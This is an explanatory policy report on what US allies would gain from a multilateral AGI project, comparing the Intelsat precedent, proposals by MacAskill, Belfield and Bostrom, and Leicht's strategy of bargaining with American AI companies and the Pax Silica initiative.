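# What allied nations would gain from a multilateral AGI project: access to frontier AI and a say in its governance

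## What access and influence mean, and why allies lack them

In a multilateral AGI project, several governments would jointly sponsor and meaningfully oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). No such project exists. A few private companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems, and US allies depend on what those companies choose to sell and what the US government allows them to sell. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study of an older technology-sharing venture, a joint project would give allied nations more access to leading AI technology and more influence over the development and governance of AGI.

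### The terms

AGI is an AI system, or a set of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work as well as capable humans can. Definitions vary, however. The 2025 study sets the threshold at the performance of the most capable humans. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill also requires the system to work more cheaply than the humans it replaces, and he doesn't limit the tasks to cognitive ones.

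Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Lawmakers want a more fixed definition, so California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Allied nations are countries with security ties to the United States, such as the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. A middle power is a country with real economic or diplomatic weight that hosts no leading frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applied California's computing threshold as of 30 July 2026 and classed Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the European Union as a whole as middle powers. France and Canada were borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose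 models, but outside estimates of their computing use put both companies below the threshold. Allies and middle powers only partly overlap. India and Nigeria, for example, are on the paper's list of middle powers but are not American allies in the sense used here.

Proposals for a joint project differ in form. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would give the United States and eight other founding members shares and votes in a new international organisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between allied governments and private companies, again under American leadership.

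### Degrees of access

Access is the ability to use frontier AI. It comes in degrees, much as Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies. For an ally, the degrees differ mostly in what it would still have if the supplier stopped providing AI.

Public products, the apps and subscriptions that any customer in a permitted country can buy, give the least access. Anthropic, for example, offers its model Claude Fable 5.2 on every paid plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. API access gives more. The customer's own software sends requests to the model over the internet, while the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay on the provider's machines. The broadcaster TRT World describes the connection as monitored, rate-limited and revocable. The company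 can end either kind of access at once by refusing the next request, and the American government can compel it to do so. An export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

A supplier can restrict access without withdrawing it entirely. The policy analyst Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives* that it can raise prices, or throttle foreign customers when it wants its chips for something else, and that a country can't stockpile AI capability as it does oil to protect itself. In ordinary commercial use, access changes more slowly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2, a year after its release. But that date is part of a vendor's product schedule, which is much weaker than a commitment between governments.

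Some models are never released to the general public. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to customers it has vetted. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. An ally's cyber defenders would want these versions most, but they could easily lose access, since the company approves each customer separately and can drop one overnight without affecting the others. The think tank ORF Middle East sees the limited release of an earlier Mythos model in April 2026 as a shift to "state-mediated distribution", which would give governments as well as companies control over who gets access.

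Some outside organizations get to test models before their public release. Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, both did this for Fable 5.2. A developer can end the arrangement by withholding its next model, so testers have to secure access again for each release. Law could change this, but Schwab and colleagues found that outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions they studied imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

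Shared technical data means the designs, methods and results that let a partner's engineers understand a system and perhaps build one. Members of Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, had free access to all the inventions and technical information behind its system. A country that shares data can stop sending more at any time, but it can't take back what its partner's engineers have already learned. That knowledge becomes less valuable as the field advances. In AI this would probably happen quickly, given that three American companies released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026.

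Unlike access through a provider, a copy of a model's weights lets anyone with enough chips run the model independently, retrain it, or remove its safety layers. The supplier cannot recall the copy and can only withhold the next version. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, offer this control to everyone, but they lag the best closed models, and every November flagship on TecAdmin's list is closed. Chatham House also cautions that relying on models such as DeepSeek's may leave a middle power dependent, presumably on the developer's willingness to keep publishing.

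Domestic compute, meaning data centres on a country's own soil and under its own laws, is the hardest form of access for foreigners to cut off, but it is still vulnerable. The Japanese venture Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the cluster is therefore still subject to American jurisdiction. Washington could block new chips by changing a licence rule, though the installed ones would keep working and lose their value over years. A country also needs frontier weights, because without them its data centres can run only weaker models.

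### Degrees of influence

Influence is a say in how developers build AI, who may use it and under what rules. Consultation is the weakest form, and allies have plenty of it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits Canada, Britain, South Korea, the Netherlands and France with leading recent international AI initiatives. On 9 November 2026 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, backed a call organised by the French president. They pledged to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué did not specify a timetable or sanctions.

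A government has more force when it regulates its own market, but only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law. They also describe a dispute over how far such law can reach. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, so European rules change the documents but not the model. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market costs too much, so the European standard would become global for the companies that signed. The answer may well depend on the duty, because a disclosure rule is easier to confine to one market than a requirement about training.

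Testing models also belongs on this scale, but only if the tester's findings can delay or change a release. Almost every evaluation body in the same twenty jurisdictions lacks the power to act on its findings. A body without that power gives its government useful warning, but the developer still decides what to release and when.

Shareholders have a claim on profits and sometimes a vote. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes that AGI companies encourage wide international shareholding within a framework that governments define. In MacAskill's draft treaty, however, private companies that buy into the project would share its profits but have no vote.

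How much influence a vote gives depends on its weight and the decision rule. The same draft gives the United States 52 percent of the votes and requires only a simple majority for ordinary decisions, so the United States could win those even if every ally voted against it. A veto allows its holder to block a decision without a majority, but not to initiate one.

Physical control of chips or weights works even if another party ignores a vote. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the project's data centres. He would also encrypt the weights and split them among those members, if technically feasible, so that no government could run the model alone.

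A country can have access to frontier AI without influence over how it is governed, or influence without access. Under the draft treaty, a country that stayed outside the project but agreed not to train frontier models could buy API access and receive a share of the profits, but only members would have influence over decisions. A non-member's hospitals might use the model every day while its government had no say in the model's rules. The European Union today is closer to the reverse. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) describes a Europe that writes rules for a technology whose capabilities it doesn't control, and cites the European Commission's warning about frontier systems that "others can suddenly switch off".

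### Who leads the frontier in late 2026

American companies lead in AI, well ahead of any company in an allied country. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into one index. In the version launched on 27 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth, at 50. The best Chinese model on the list, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

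The top of the ranking has changed since then, with Fable 5.2 reaching 65 on the index in November. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it leads only at its most expensive setting, and that the top models tie at 62 one setting lower. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different benchmark. Which company leads depends on the test and changes from week to week, but this hardly matters to an ally because all of these companies answer to the same government.

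Mistral Large 4, from the French company that is Europe's best-known developer, scored 25 on the October index. This figure deserves some caution because it comes from an automated news summary, Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). The model had scored 38 on the previous version of the index, and its score fell because the new version is harder and has more private test material, not because the model changed. It was 33 points behind Opus 5.5 and also trailed Claude Haiku 5.5, a lesser Anthropic model, which scored 36. South Korea does respectably by number of models. Its science ministry, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, but Brookings judges the Korean models to be below the best from either country.

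Much of the gap is due to money. Brookings cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion for American private investment in AI in 2025, and expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. Leicht adds that the lead is self-reinforcing, since revenue from today's best models pays for tomorrow's data centres. Allies lack influence because the companies that set a model's capabilities are outside their jurisdiction, and a government that can neither license nor tax a developer has few ways to steer it before the model is finished.

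### Three positions

One response is the joint project, in which the United States and its allies would develop AGI together and the allies would hold shares and votes. A second is to keep buying from American companies and bargain for guarantees. Chatham House, for example, advises trading specialised national capabilities for assured long-term access. The third is to build without the United States, alone or with other middle powers. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that eight European groups, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, pledged joint AI projects in December 2026, though such a pledge falls well short of a frontier programme.

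Supporters of these positions disagree about how reliably the United States has provided access, and whether joining a joint project would give allies the technology itself or only better terms for using it. They also disagree about whether allied votes would constrain the United States, and whether it would ever agree to a project in which they did. Finally, they disagree about what allies would give up by joining, which in MacAskill's draft includes the freedom to train the largest models without the project's permission.

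## The case for a US-led project with allied members

The main precedent for a joint project is Intelsat, through which the United States shared satellite communications with its allies in the 1960s. Forethought bases its claim about what allies would gain on Intelsat, which gave European countries access to the underlying technology and a say in governing the system. Earlier writers had mostly compared an AGI project with CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, or with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Forethought thinks Intelsat is at least as useful a comparison, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, as they did communications satellites.

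### How Intelsat came about

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human into space in April 1961, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network in a report, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May. According to Forethought, the United States also wanted to gain influence in developing countries and to prevent a private system planned by AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries.

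The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 set up COMSAT, a private company with a public mandate. Telephone companies and other carriers held half of its shares, the public held the rest, and the president chose three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT's fifteenth-anniversary booklet (COMSAT, 1978) describes the company's task as building a global system in cooperation with organisations in other countries. Congress passed the act before the government had discussed the idea with any ally, which matters a good deal to Forethought's argument. The United States had the money and technology to build the network alone, and no foreign government had put much pressure on it to share.

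European governments were in a weak position. They met three times in 1963 to decide whether and how to join. The Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Conference on Satellite Communications* describes the body they created to agree a common policy before the talks with Washington. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but concluded that European technology wasn't good enough. They were probably right, since France and Germany didn't launch a communications satellite until 1974, and even then they used an American rocket. So they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

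The two sides met in Rome in February 1964. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* lists among American aims letting other countries invest in the system in return for a part in its design, ownership and management, and letting their companies compete for contracts. The Americans also insisted on inviting Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance the Europeans. Governments began signing the interim agreements that August, two years after the act.

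### What members got for their money

Each member of Intelsat had a percentage quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out these terms and puts the cost of the satellites and their control equipment at $200 million, so a country with a 5 percent quota owed $10 million. Members also paid for the capacity they used, at a rate that covered running costs, depreciation and a return on capital. Intelsat credited the capital part of those charges back to members in proportion to their quotas, so a country that used the satellites little relative to its quota could earn money from heavier users.

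Members could own and operate earth stations, the ground antennas that link a national telephone network to the satellites, once Intelsat's committee had approved them. Their companies could bid for work, but COMSAT, which managed the system, had to buy the best equipment at the best price. It tried to spread contracts in proportion to members' quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. This kept costs down, though it presumably did little for countries whose firms couldn't yet match American ones.

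The Intelsat precedent is weaker on technical data than it looks. The agreement in the UK Foreign Office's edition doesn't give members the unrestricted access that Forethought describes. Contractors had to disclose what they learned on Intelsat work, and members could use it without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's own system. A French engineer could use the results to bid for the next Intelsat satellite but had no right under the agreement to use them in a French network. The clause also excluded rockets and any contract COMSAT had signed before August 1964, so it probably didn't cover the first satellite, which COMSAT had already ordered. Members could also learn by nominating technicians to help assess designs.

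Intelsat provided service quickly. It launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Forethought rightly counts this as a success, although the agreement had aimed for basic global coverage in late 1967. Europe took much longer to master the technology. According to a European Space Agency history, the United States still controlled the technology and dominated Intelsat at the beginning of the 1970s.

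Allies also gained influence slowly. The interim agreements gave the United States a majority of the votes, and allies accepted this partly because the same agreements committed everyone to negotiate permanent ones later. Those talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973, three years later than the parties had hoped. They reduced the American share of the votes, made it easier for members to set up regional systems, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. Allies might not be able to wait that long for a bigger say in an AGI project, as they could with a telephone network, because the decisions they most want to influence could all be made during the interim period.

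### Where satellites and AGI differ

Forethought lists four differences between satellite communications and AGI, and judges that two would make an agreement easier. The first is that AGI's benefits would be larger. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and AGI would be worth far more because it could do most kinds of work. An ally might accept a small share on American terms if that share were valuable enough. The second is that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories can't currently replace. This gives allies more bargaining power, though Forethought adds that a more equal negotiation could also be slower.

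The military uses of AGI make sharing harder. AGI could improve intelligence analysis, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research, and the United States might not want to share any of these capabilities. Even Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from military satellite programmes because of American arms-export rules. Forethought proposes giving a few founding members full access to the technology and a larger group less. If necessary, the project could admit only the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

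Lastly, governments have done much less to develop AI than they did to develop satellites. In the 1960s the Department of Defense and NASA produced much of the early satellite technology, and the US government owned every American launcher. Private companies now build the leading AI models and own almost all the chips. Forethought expects governments to become more involved as costs and security worries grow, but doesn't know how soon. This may be the most serious of the four differences for allies, because the US government largely controlled what it offered to share in 1964, but today it would first have to bring in the companies that own the models.

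Forethought does not claim that a multilateral project is the right way to govern AGI, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. It leaves open whether anyone should centralise AGI development at all, and says the Intelsat model is irrelevant if centralisation is both undesirable and avoidable.

### From a global consortium to an allied partnership

Earlier proposals were more inclusive. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single high-security facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Any country could join. The United States and China might champion the project together, and the facility would be on neutral ground, perhaps in Singapore. The proposal offered smaller countries much the same benefits as Forethought's offers allies. States that would otherwise be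 bystanders in a technology race could influence the direction of AI and share in its benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries. For security reasons, however, many members would not have access to the research. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risk from AI, adopted the same plan.

MAGIC depended on a worldwide ban on large training runs outside the facility. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, a model already on sale. They say they don't address whether such a ban is politically feasible. This is a major omission, because the plan needs rival powers to shut down their own frontier developers and trust a shared one.

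In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that CERN is a poor model because particle physics has few military uses and frontier AI has many. He thinks a joint project with China would run too high a risk of espionage. He instead proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" of the United States, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

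Belfield's closest comparison is the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin leads it under American direction, and allies take part in three tiers. The tiers differ in how much a country pays, how much technology it receives, which subcontracts its firms can bid for and how early it gets the aircraft. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The partnership would grow in stages. Governments would first agree to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance, then build a computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model on it as a pilot. Member countries would get access to that model. If the pilot worked, they would pay for successively larger clusters and models. Later, private developers would join because the partnership would have priority access to the newest chips. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after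 notifying or consulting allies, who wouldn't have formal votes. Their influence would come from the terms they agreed before joining and from their freedom to leave.

He compares this partnership with private development and with a purely national project on seven properties:

| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure | National | Allied | Private |
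| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Not prone to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

Belfield calls a project legitimate if people widely accept its process as fair and it spreads the benefits broadly, which he thinks several elected governments could manage better than one government or a company. A safe project tests everything rigorously before releasing it. He expects an allied project to do well on safety because it would have a longer lead over rivals and so less reason to hurry. "Non-adversarial" and "peaceful" refer to avoiding a race and avoiding a war. Rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from an allied project because all its members would have to agree to the attack first. The same need for agreement would make it harder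 for one leader to misuse the technology at home. A national project ranks first on security because one government can strictly vet everyone involved, and each additional partner gives spies another way in. Private development is the most feasible because it is already happening.

These ranks are Belfield's judgement rather than measurements, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it. The allied project's five first places also overstate its advantage, because it wins on "non-adversarial", "peaceful" and "not prone to misuse" for much the same reason, that several governments would have to go along with anything reckless. Its good marks elsewhere can't really make up for ranking last on feasibility, because it would have to be set up before it could provide any of these benefits.

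Belfield also argues from cost. He expected frontier training to need hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment by 2030, enough that even the biggest companies would be betting their future on it. Brookings expects capital spending on that scale from five American companies in 2026 alone. Not all of that is for AI, and none of it is for a single shared cluster, but it suggests that American developers need allied money less than he supposed.

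### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's January 2026 proposal, written for Forethought, also puts the United States in charge but gives allies formal rights. The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The Five Eyes already have arrangements for sharing secrets, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is just as essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Other countries, including China, could become ordinary members by buying shares and accepting the rules.

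The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models, and would own the models and other intellectual property. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down or stop at dangerous moments without losing its lead. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control would be worth it.

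The project would also be very expensive. MacAskill estimates that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight founders other than the United States would together hold 15 percent of the shares and each would invest in proportion, so they would owe about $150 billion for every trillion dollars of capital. The United States and other investors would provide the rest, apart from a tenth of the shares that the project would set aside for countries in good standing.

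The United States would run the project from day to day, and allies would have a real say on only a few questions, such as which company to hire and when to release a model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this division as the central idea of the plan. It makes the United States more likely to agree and the project less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy, and allies still get most of the benefit because they have influence where it matters most.

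The terms would be interim, as Intelsat's were. Members would have to replace them within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Interim terms worked out well for Europe in 1964, because everyone expected the American lead to shrink and Europe was in a stronger bargaining position by the time of the permanent agreements. With AGI the lead might grow instead, and an ally could be weaker at the second negotiation than at the first. Forethought itself notes that the United States would in that case be less willing to trade later influence for control at the start.

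MacAskill holds all this tentatively. He thinks an international project is probably the best feasible option, better than a US-only government project, regulated private companies or a project under the United Nations. Compared with a US-only project, it would limit any one country's power more and be more likely to share benefits by formal agreement. But he worries that it would be slow and badly run, be a very unusual form of governance, and concentrate more power than well-regulated private development. He published the design as work in progress and doesn't plan to continue this line of research.

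### The danger of being left outside

In his design for Forethought, MacAskill gives allies another reason to join besides access and influence. If the United States builds AGI alone, he argues, other countries would have comparatively little control over AGI or share in its benefits, and at worst they would face "total disempowerment". Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out how that could happen.

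The argument assumes that developers can make an AGI reliably follow instructions. By default, whoever governs the project would then decide whose instructions it follows. The argument depends most on a second premise, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. If the explosion is large enough, the first project to reach AGI soon has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, while everybody else is still behind. That project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up. It would in effect have become a world government. It could choose to hand power back to other countries, but they could not force it to.

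A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government can monitor it and take it over by force. But Forethought expects the government to step in once a company looks that powerful, which would create a national project in haste and without allies. On this view, today's private development isn't a stable alternative to a US-only project, and allies who want a place in a joint project should negotiate before the government intervenes.

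An allied project would be harder for outsiders to restrain than a national one. It would have more military and economic power, it could include the whole chip supply chain, and fewer countries would be left to oppose it. Forethought argues that if there is going to be a world government, several democracies should control it, since the others could resist if one of them turned authoritarian. It doesn't argue that including allies makes a world government less likely. Members would have some protection if their share of control was real. Other countries would have to rely on promises that the project would respect their sovereignty and share its gains.

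Forethought doesn't want to extend that control to every country, partly because the US government would never accept it. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join an allied project. Finally, it argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while extending representation to the whole world multiplies it by less than another hundred. People in countries likely to be left out, such as India or Nigeria, may find this less persuasive than people in likely members such as Canada.

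The strength of the argument for an ally depends on whether an intelligence explosion happens and how it unfolds. Forethought thinks one is fairly likely, but says nobody yet knows how fast it would be, how long it would last or how far a single project could take it without outside help. If the leading project still needed Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories at every step, other governments could hold it back, and if rivals caught up within months, it would have no lasting advantage to exploit. Forethought also lists a less dramatic possibility, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. A country outside the project would then be worse off than a member but could still buy AI from competing developers, so the case for joining would rest on more modest benefits, like those Intelsat gave its members.

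## The case for buying from American companies and bargaining for guarantees

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks allies should keep buying AI from American companies and make themselves hard to cut off by supplying what the American AI industry needs, such as chip equipment, industrial data, energy and building sites. Allies could start without a treaty and wouldn't have to make the large investment that MacAskill's project would require of its founders, but they wouldn't get a vote on how the AI is governed.

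### Making allies costly to cut off

Leicht told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that a country without its own frontier model will by default suffer the disruption AI causes and get little of the benefit. He admits that a lead of a few months may not matter much yet. If an American company discovers a better material in spring and a European rival discovers it in summer, either might need 24 months to manufacture a product. But as testing and manufacturing speed up, the leader could patent discoveries first and use the results from each product to improve the next, so a small lead would grow into a large one.

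His remedy relies on things that would stay scarce even if intelligence became cheap. For example, an AI might design a drug, but somebody would still have to test it and build the plant that makes it. Europe, Japan and South Korea are already good at this kind of work. Leicht (2025), in *Forging a Pax Silica*, adds chip manufacturing and high-quality data, which developers need to build the models. He also thinks Washington has a strategic reason to want allied factories on its side, because China is particularly good at expanding its own.

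If American companies came to depend on these contributions, an export ban would hurt them as well as the ally. Leicht considers this a firmer basis for an alliance than shared values, which haven't protected allies from changes in American politics. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to solve the problem, since it might have its own security objections to exporting the best models for nothing in return. The drawback of his approach is that the ally gets no unconditional promise. It has to keep producing something the United States wants, and either side can reopen the terms.

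He also thinks voters would accept this more readily than an expensive attempt to catch up. Persuading Germans to build frontier models seems nearly impossible to him, but they might agree to make industrial components with American AI in exchange for access to the best systems.

Leicht and Forethought both worry about government AI projects but draw different lessons. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht warns that countries may one day need near-frontier models to defend themselves when state-run projects control those models and don't want to share them. He notes that some American policy writers already question sharing even within the Five Eyes. He concludes that countries should have something to trade before that happens, while Forethought concludes that allies should secure membership before such a project starts. An ally could do both, and having something to trade would presumably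 get it better terms of membership.

### What allies could offer

Sites for data centres are the most immediate thing allies can trade. In a compute-for-access deal, a government helps American companies build data centres on its territory and gets assured access to their models in return. A company might agree because delays are expensive. Financial modelling by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that doubling the price of electricity would cost an American data centre less than a one-year delay, and that moderate tariffs on its servers would cost about a third as much as the delay. So an ally's offer to connect a site a year sooner would be worth more than free electricity. Subsidies do much less, because most of a data centre's cost is computing equipment, which is priced about the same everywhere.

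But other countries can make the same offer. WITA, an American trade association, points out that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have cheap industrial-scale energy and state funds to invest in data centres. A European government that asked for too much in return for a site might lose the project to the Gulf. Leicht seems to recognise the problem, as he writes in a later essay, *Alliance Engine*, that hosting foreign data centres is not in itself a geopolitical strategy.

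*Alliance Engine* puts more weight on industrial AI, meaning AI that runs factories, designs machinery and manages production. The economist Cristina Caffarra quotes the essay at length to attack it in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). By her account, Leicht wants European manufacturers to form joint ventures with American AI developers, and wants governments to subsidise the ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. The developer would provide the model, and the manufacturer would provide its data and knowledge of the process. Leicht expects both to profit and neither to be able to take over the other's role.

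This strategy suits some allies much better than others. In a longer transcript of the interview published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Reed says it is fairly easy for Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands and asks what everyone else should do. Leicht replies that there are many narrow policies, which differ by country. The blogger guywj suggests in *The Future's Not Set* that allies pool whatever each controls and negotiate for frontier access together. Even if the coalition fell apart, its members would have spent far less than the $500 billion Leicht estimates for an allied frontier model. They could also use the coalition to organise such a model later if it held. Pooling would help countries with little to offer alone, but those with the most to offer might prefer a separate deal.

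### Pax Silica and the G7 proposals

The US government offers a similar exchange. In December 2025 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, announced Pax Silica, which offers partners a part in American software and AI infrastructure in return for their chip-making, critical minerals and advanced manufacturing. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia as members, with Taiwan, Canada and the European Union among the guests. But Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts say in a Hungarian analysis from April 2026, also titled *Pax Silica*, that the Netherlands hadn't signed. Dutch membership matters because ASML's machines are among the most valuable things any ally could bring.

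The EU and several European states joined Pax Silica in June 2026. That month, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that the State Department had expanded the initiative. WITA had earlier described Brussels as unwilling or unable to join, because members accept American assumptions about how fast to deploy AI and who makes the rules. In *The ‘Pax Silica’ Initiative Points to a New, Stratified World*, Rondeaux (2026) warns that members that don't also invest in their own innovation may lock themselves into a subordinate position.

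Pax Silica rests on a declaration, which governments normally use for political commitments that no court can enforce. Its members had no evident protection from the June export order, and users in Japan and Britain lost access to the two Anthropic models along with everyone else. Experts told Axios that officials were improvising decisions about access to advanced models, and that these erratic export controls undermined the government's own attempt to sell American AI abroad.

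Agreements with a single ally haven't been safe either. Leicht had presented the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal as a model for other middle powers. In the week he wrote about Pax Silica, news came that the United States had stopped delivering on the deal, apparently to win British concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* cites American pressure on Britain as a warning about special relationships based on AI. The episode is a problem for Leicht's argument, because leverage over AI doesn't protect an ally if Washington cares more about something else. He admits he hasn't heard a good answer to this, and says Pax Silica will fail unless the rest of American foreign policy respects the deals.

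Another idea, a "trusted partners" scheme, came up at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, in June 2026. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the leaders were working out the scheme. Rose (2026), in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, described it as an attempt to get companies to share frontier models. Governments would presumably agree on which countries could receive models too sensitive for general sale.

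The other proposal came from the companies. At a closed-door lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing models. Canada supported the coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments. The trusted-partner scheme would mainly give allies access, while the coalition would give them some say over the rules under American leadership.

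The summit didn't quickly change American policy. Two weeks later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models and judging partners by how much they could help the United States win the AI race. The November pledge partly overlaps with the coalition, but it came from seven AI companies rather than governments.

This partly supports Leicht, who had argued since 2025 that Washington would value allies for what they contributed. It also shows that allies have gained little from contributing so far. He could fairly reply that nobody has tried his strategy yet, because the deep industrial ties he recommends have barely begun to form.

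### Buying shares in the developers

Allies could also buy shares in the companies they depend on. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines private companies building AGI under the regulation of their host government, with investors around the world free to own shares. Foreign governments could invest through pension funds or sovereign wealth funds but wouldn't have to, so the model needs no large public budget. Bostrom expects AI companies to object less to new investors than to nationalisation or a competing government project.

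The main benefit for an ally would be money. Leicht worries that AI will move revenue from local firms to American software companies, where allied governments can't tax it. Owning shares in those companies could return some of it. If a country's customers generate 4 percent of a developer's profits, and its citizens and pension funds own 4 percent of the company, they have a claim on about as much profit as those customers provide. Intelsat similarly tied ownership quotas to expected use. But the price of the shares would already reflect the profits investors expect, so a country would come out ahead only if AGI turned out to be more profitable than the market had assumed, which is also when it would most need the money.

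The shares might also bring votes. Four percent of the ordinary shares would usually carry 4 percent of the votes on matters such as electing directors or approving a merger, though a company can sell shares with few votes or none. Shareholders don't normally decide when to release a model or which countries may use it. The US government can review foreign investments in sensitive technology and block them on security grounds, so an ally would probably find it easier to buy a small passive stake than one large enough to put its own candidate on the board.

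Ownership wouldn't exempt anyone from American law. Bostrom describes his model as something like a double veto, in which a step goes ahead only if the company and the host government both favour it. Foreign shareholders can at most influence the company. Even if foreigners had owned every share in Anthropic in June, the company would still have had to obey the export order. The host government could also raise taxes on the profits, and foreign shareholders would have no vote on the increase. Bostrom says his model is compatible with, for example, an extra ten percentage points of tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, but not with rates close to 100 percent.

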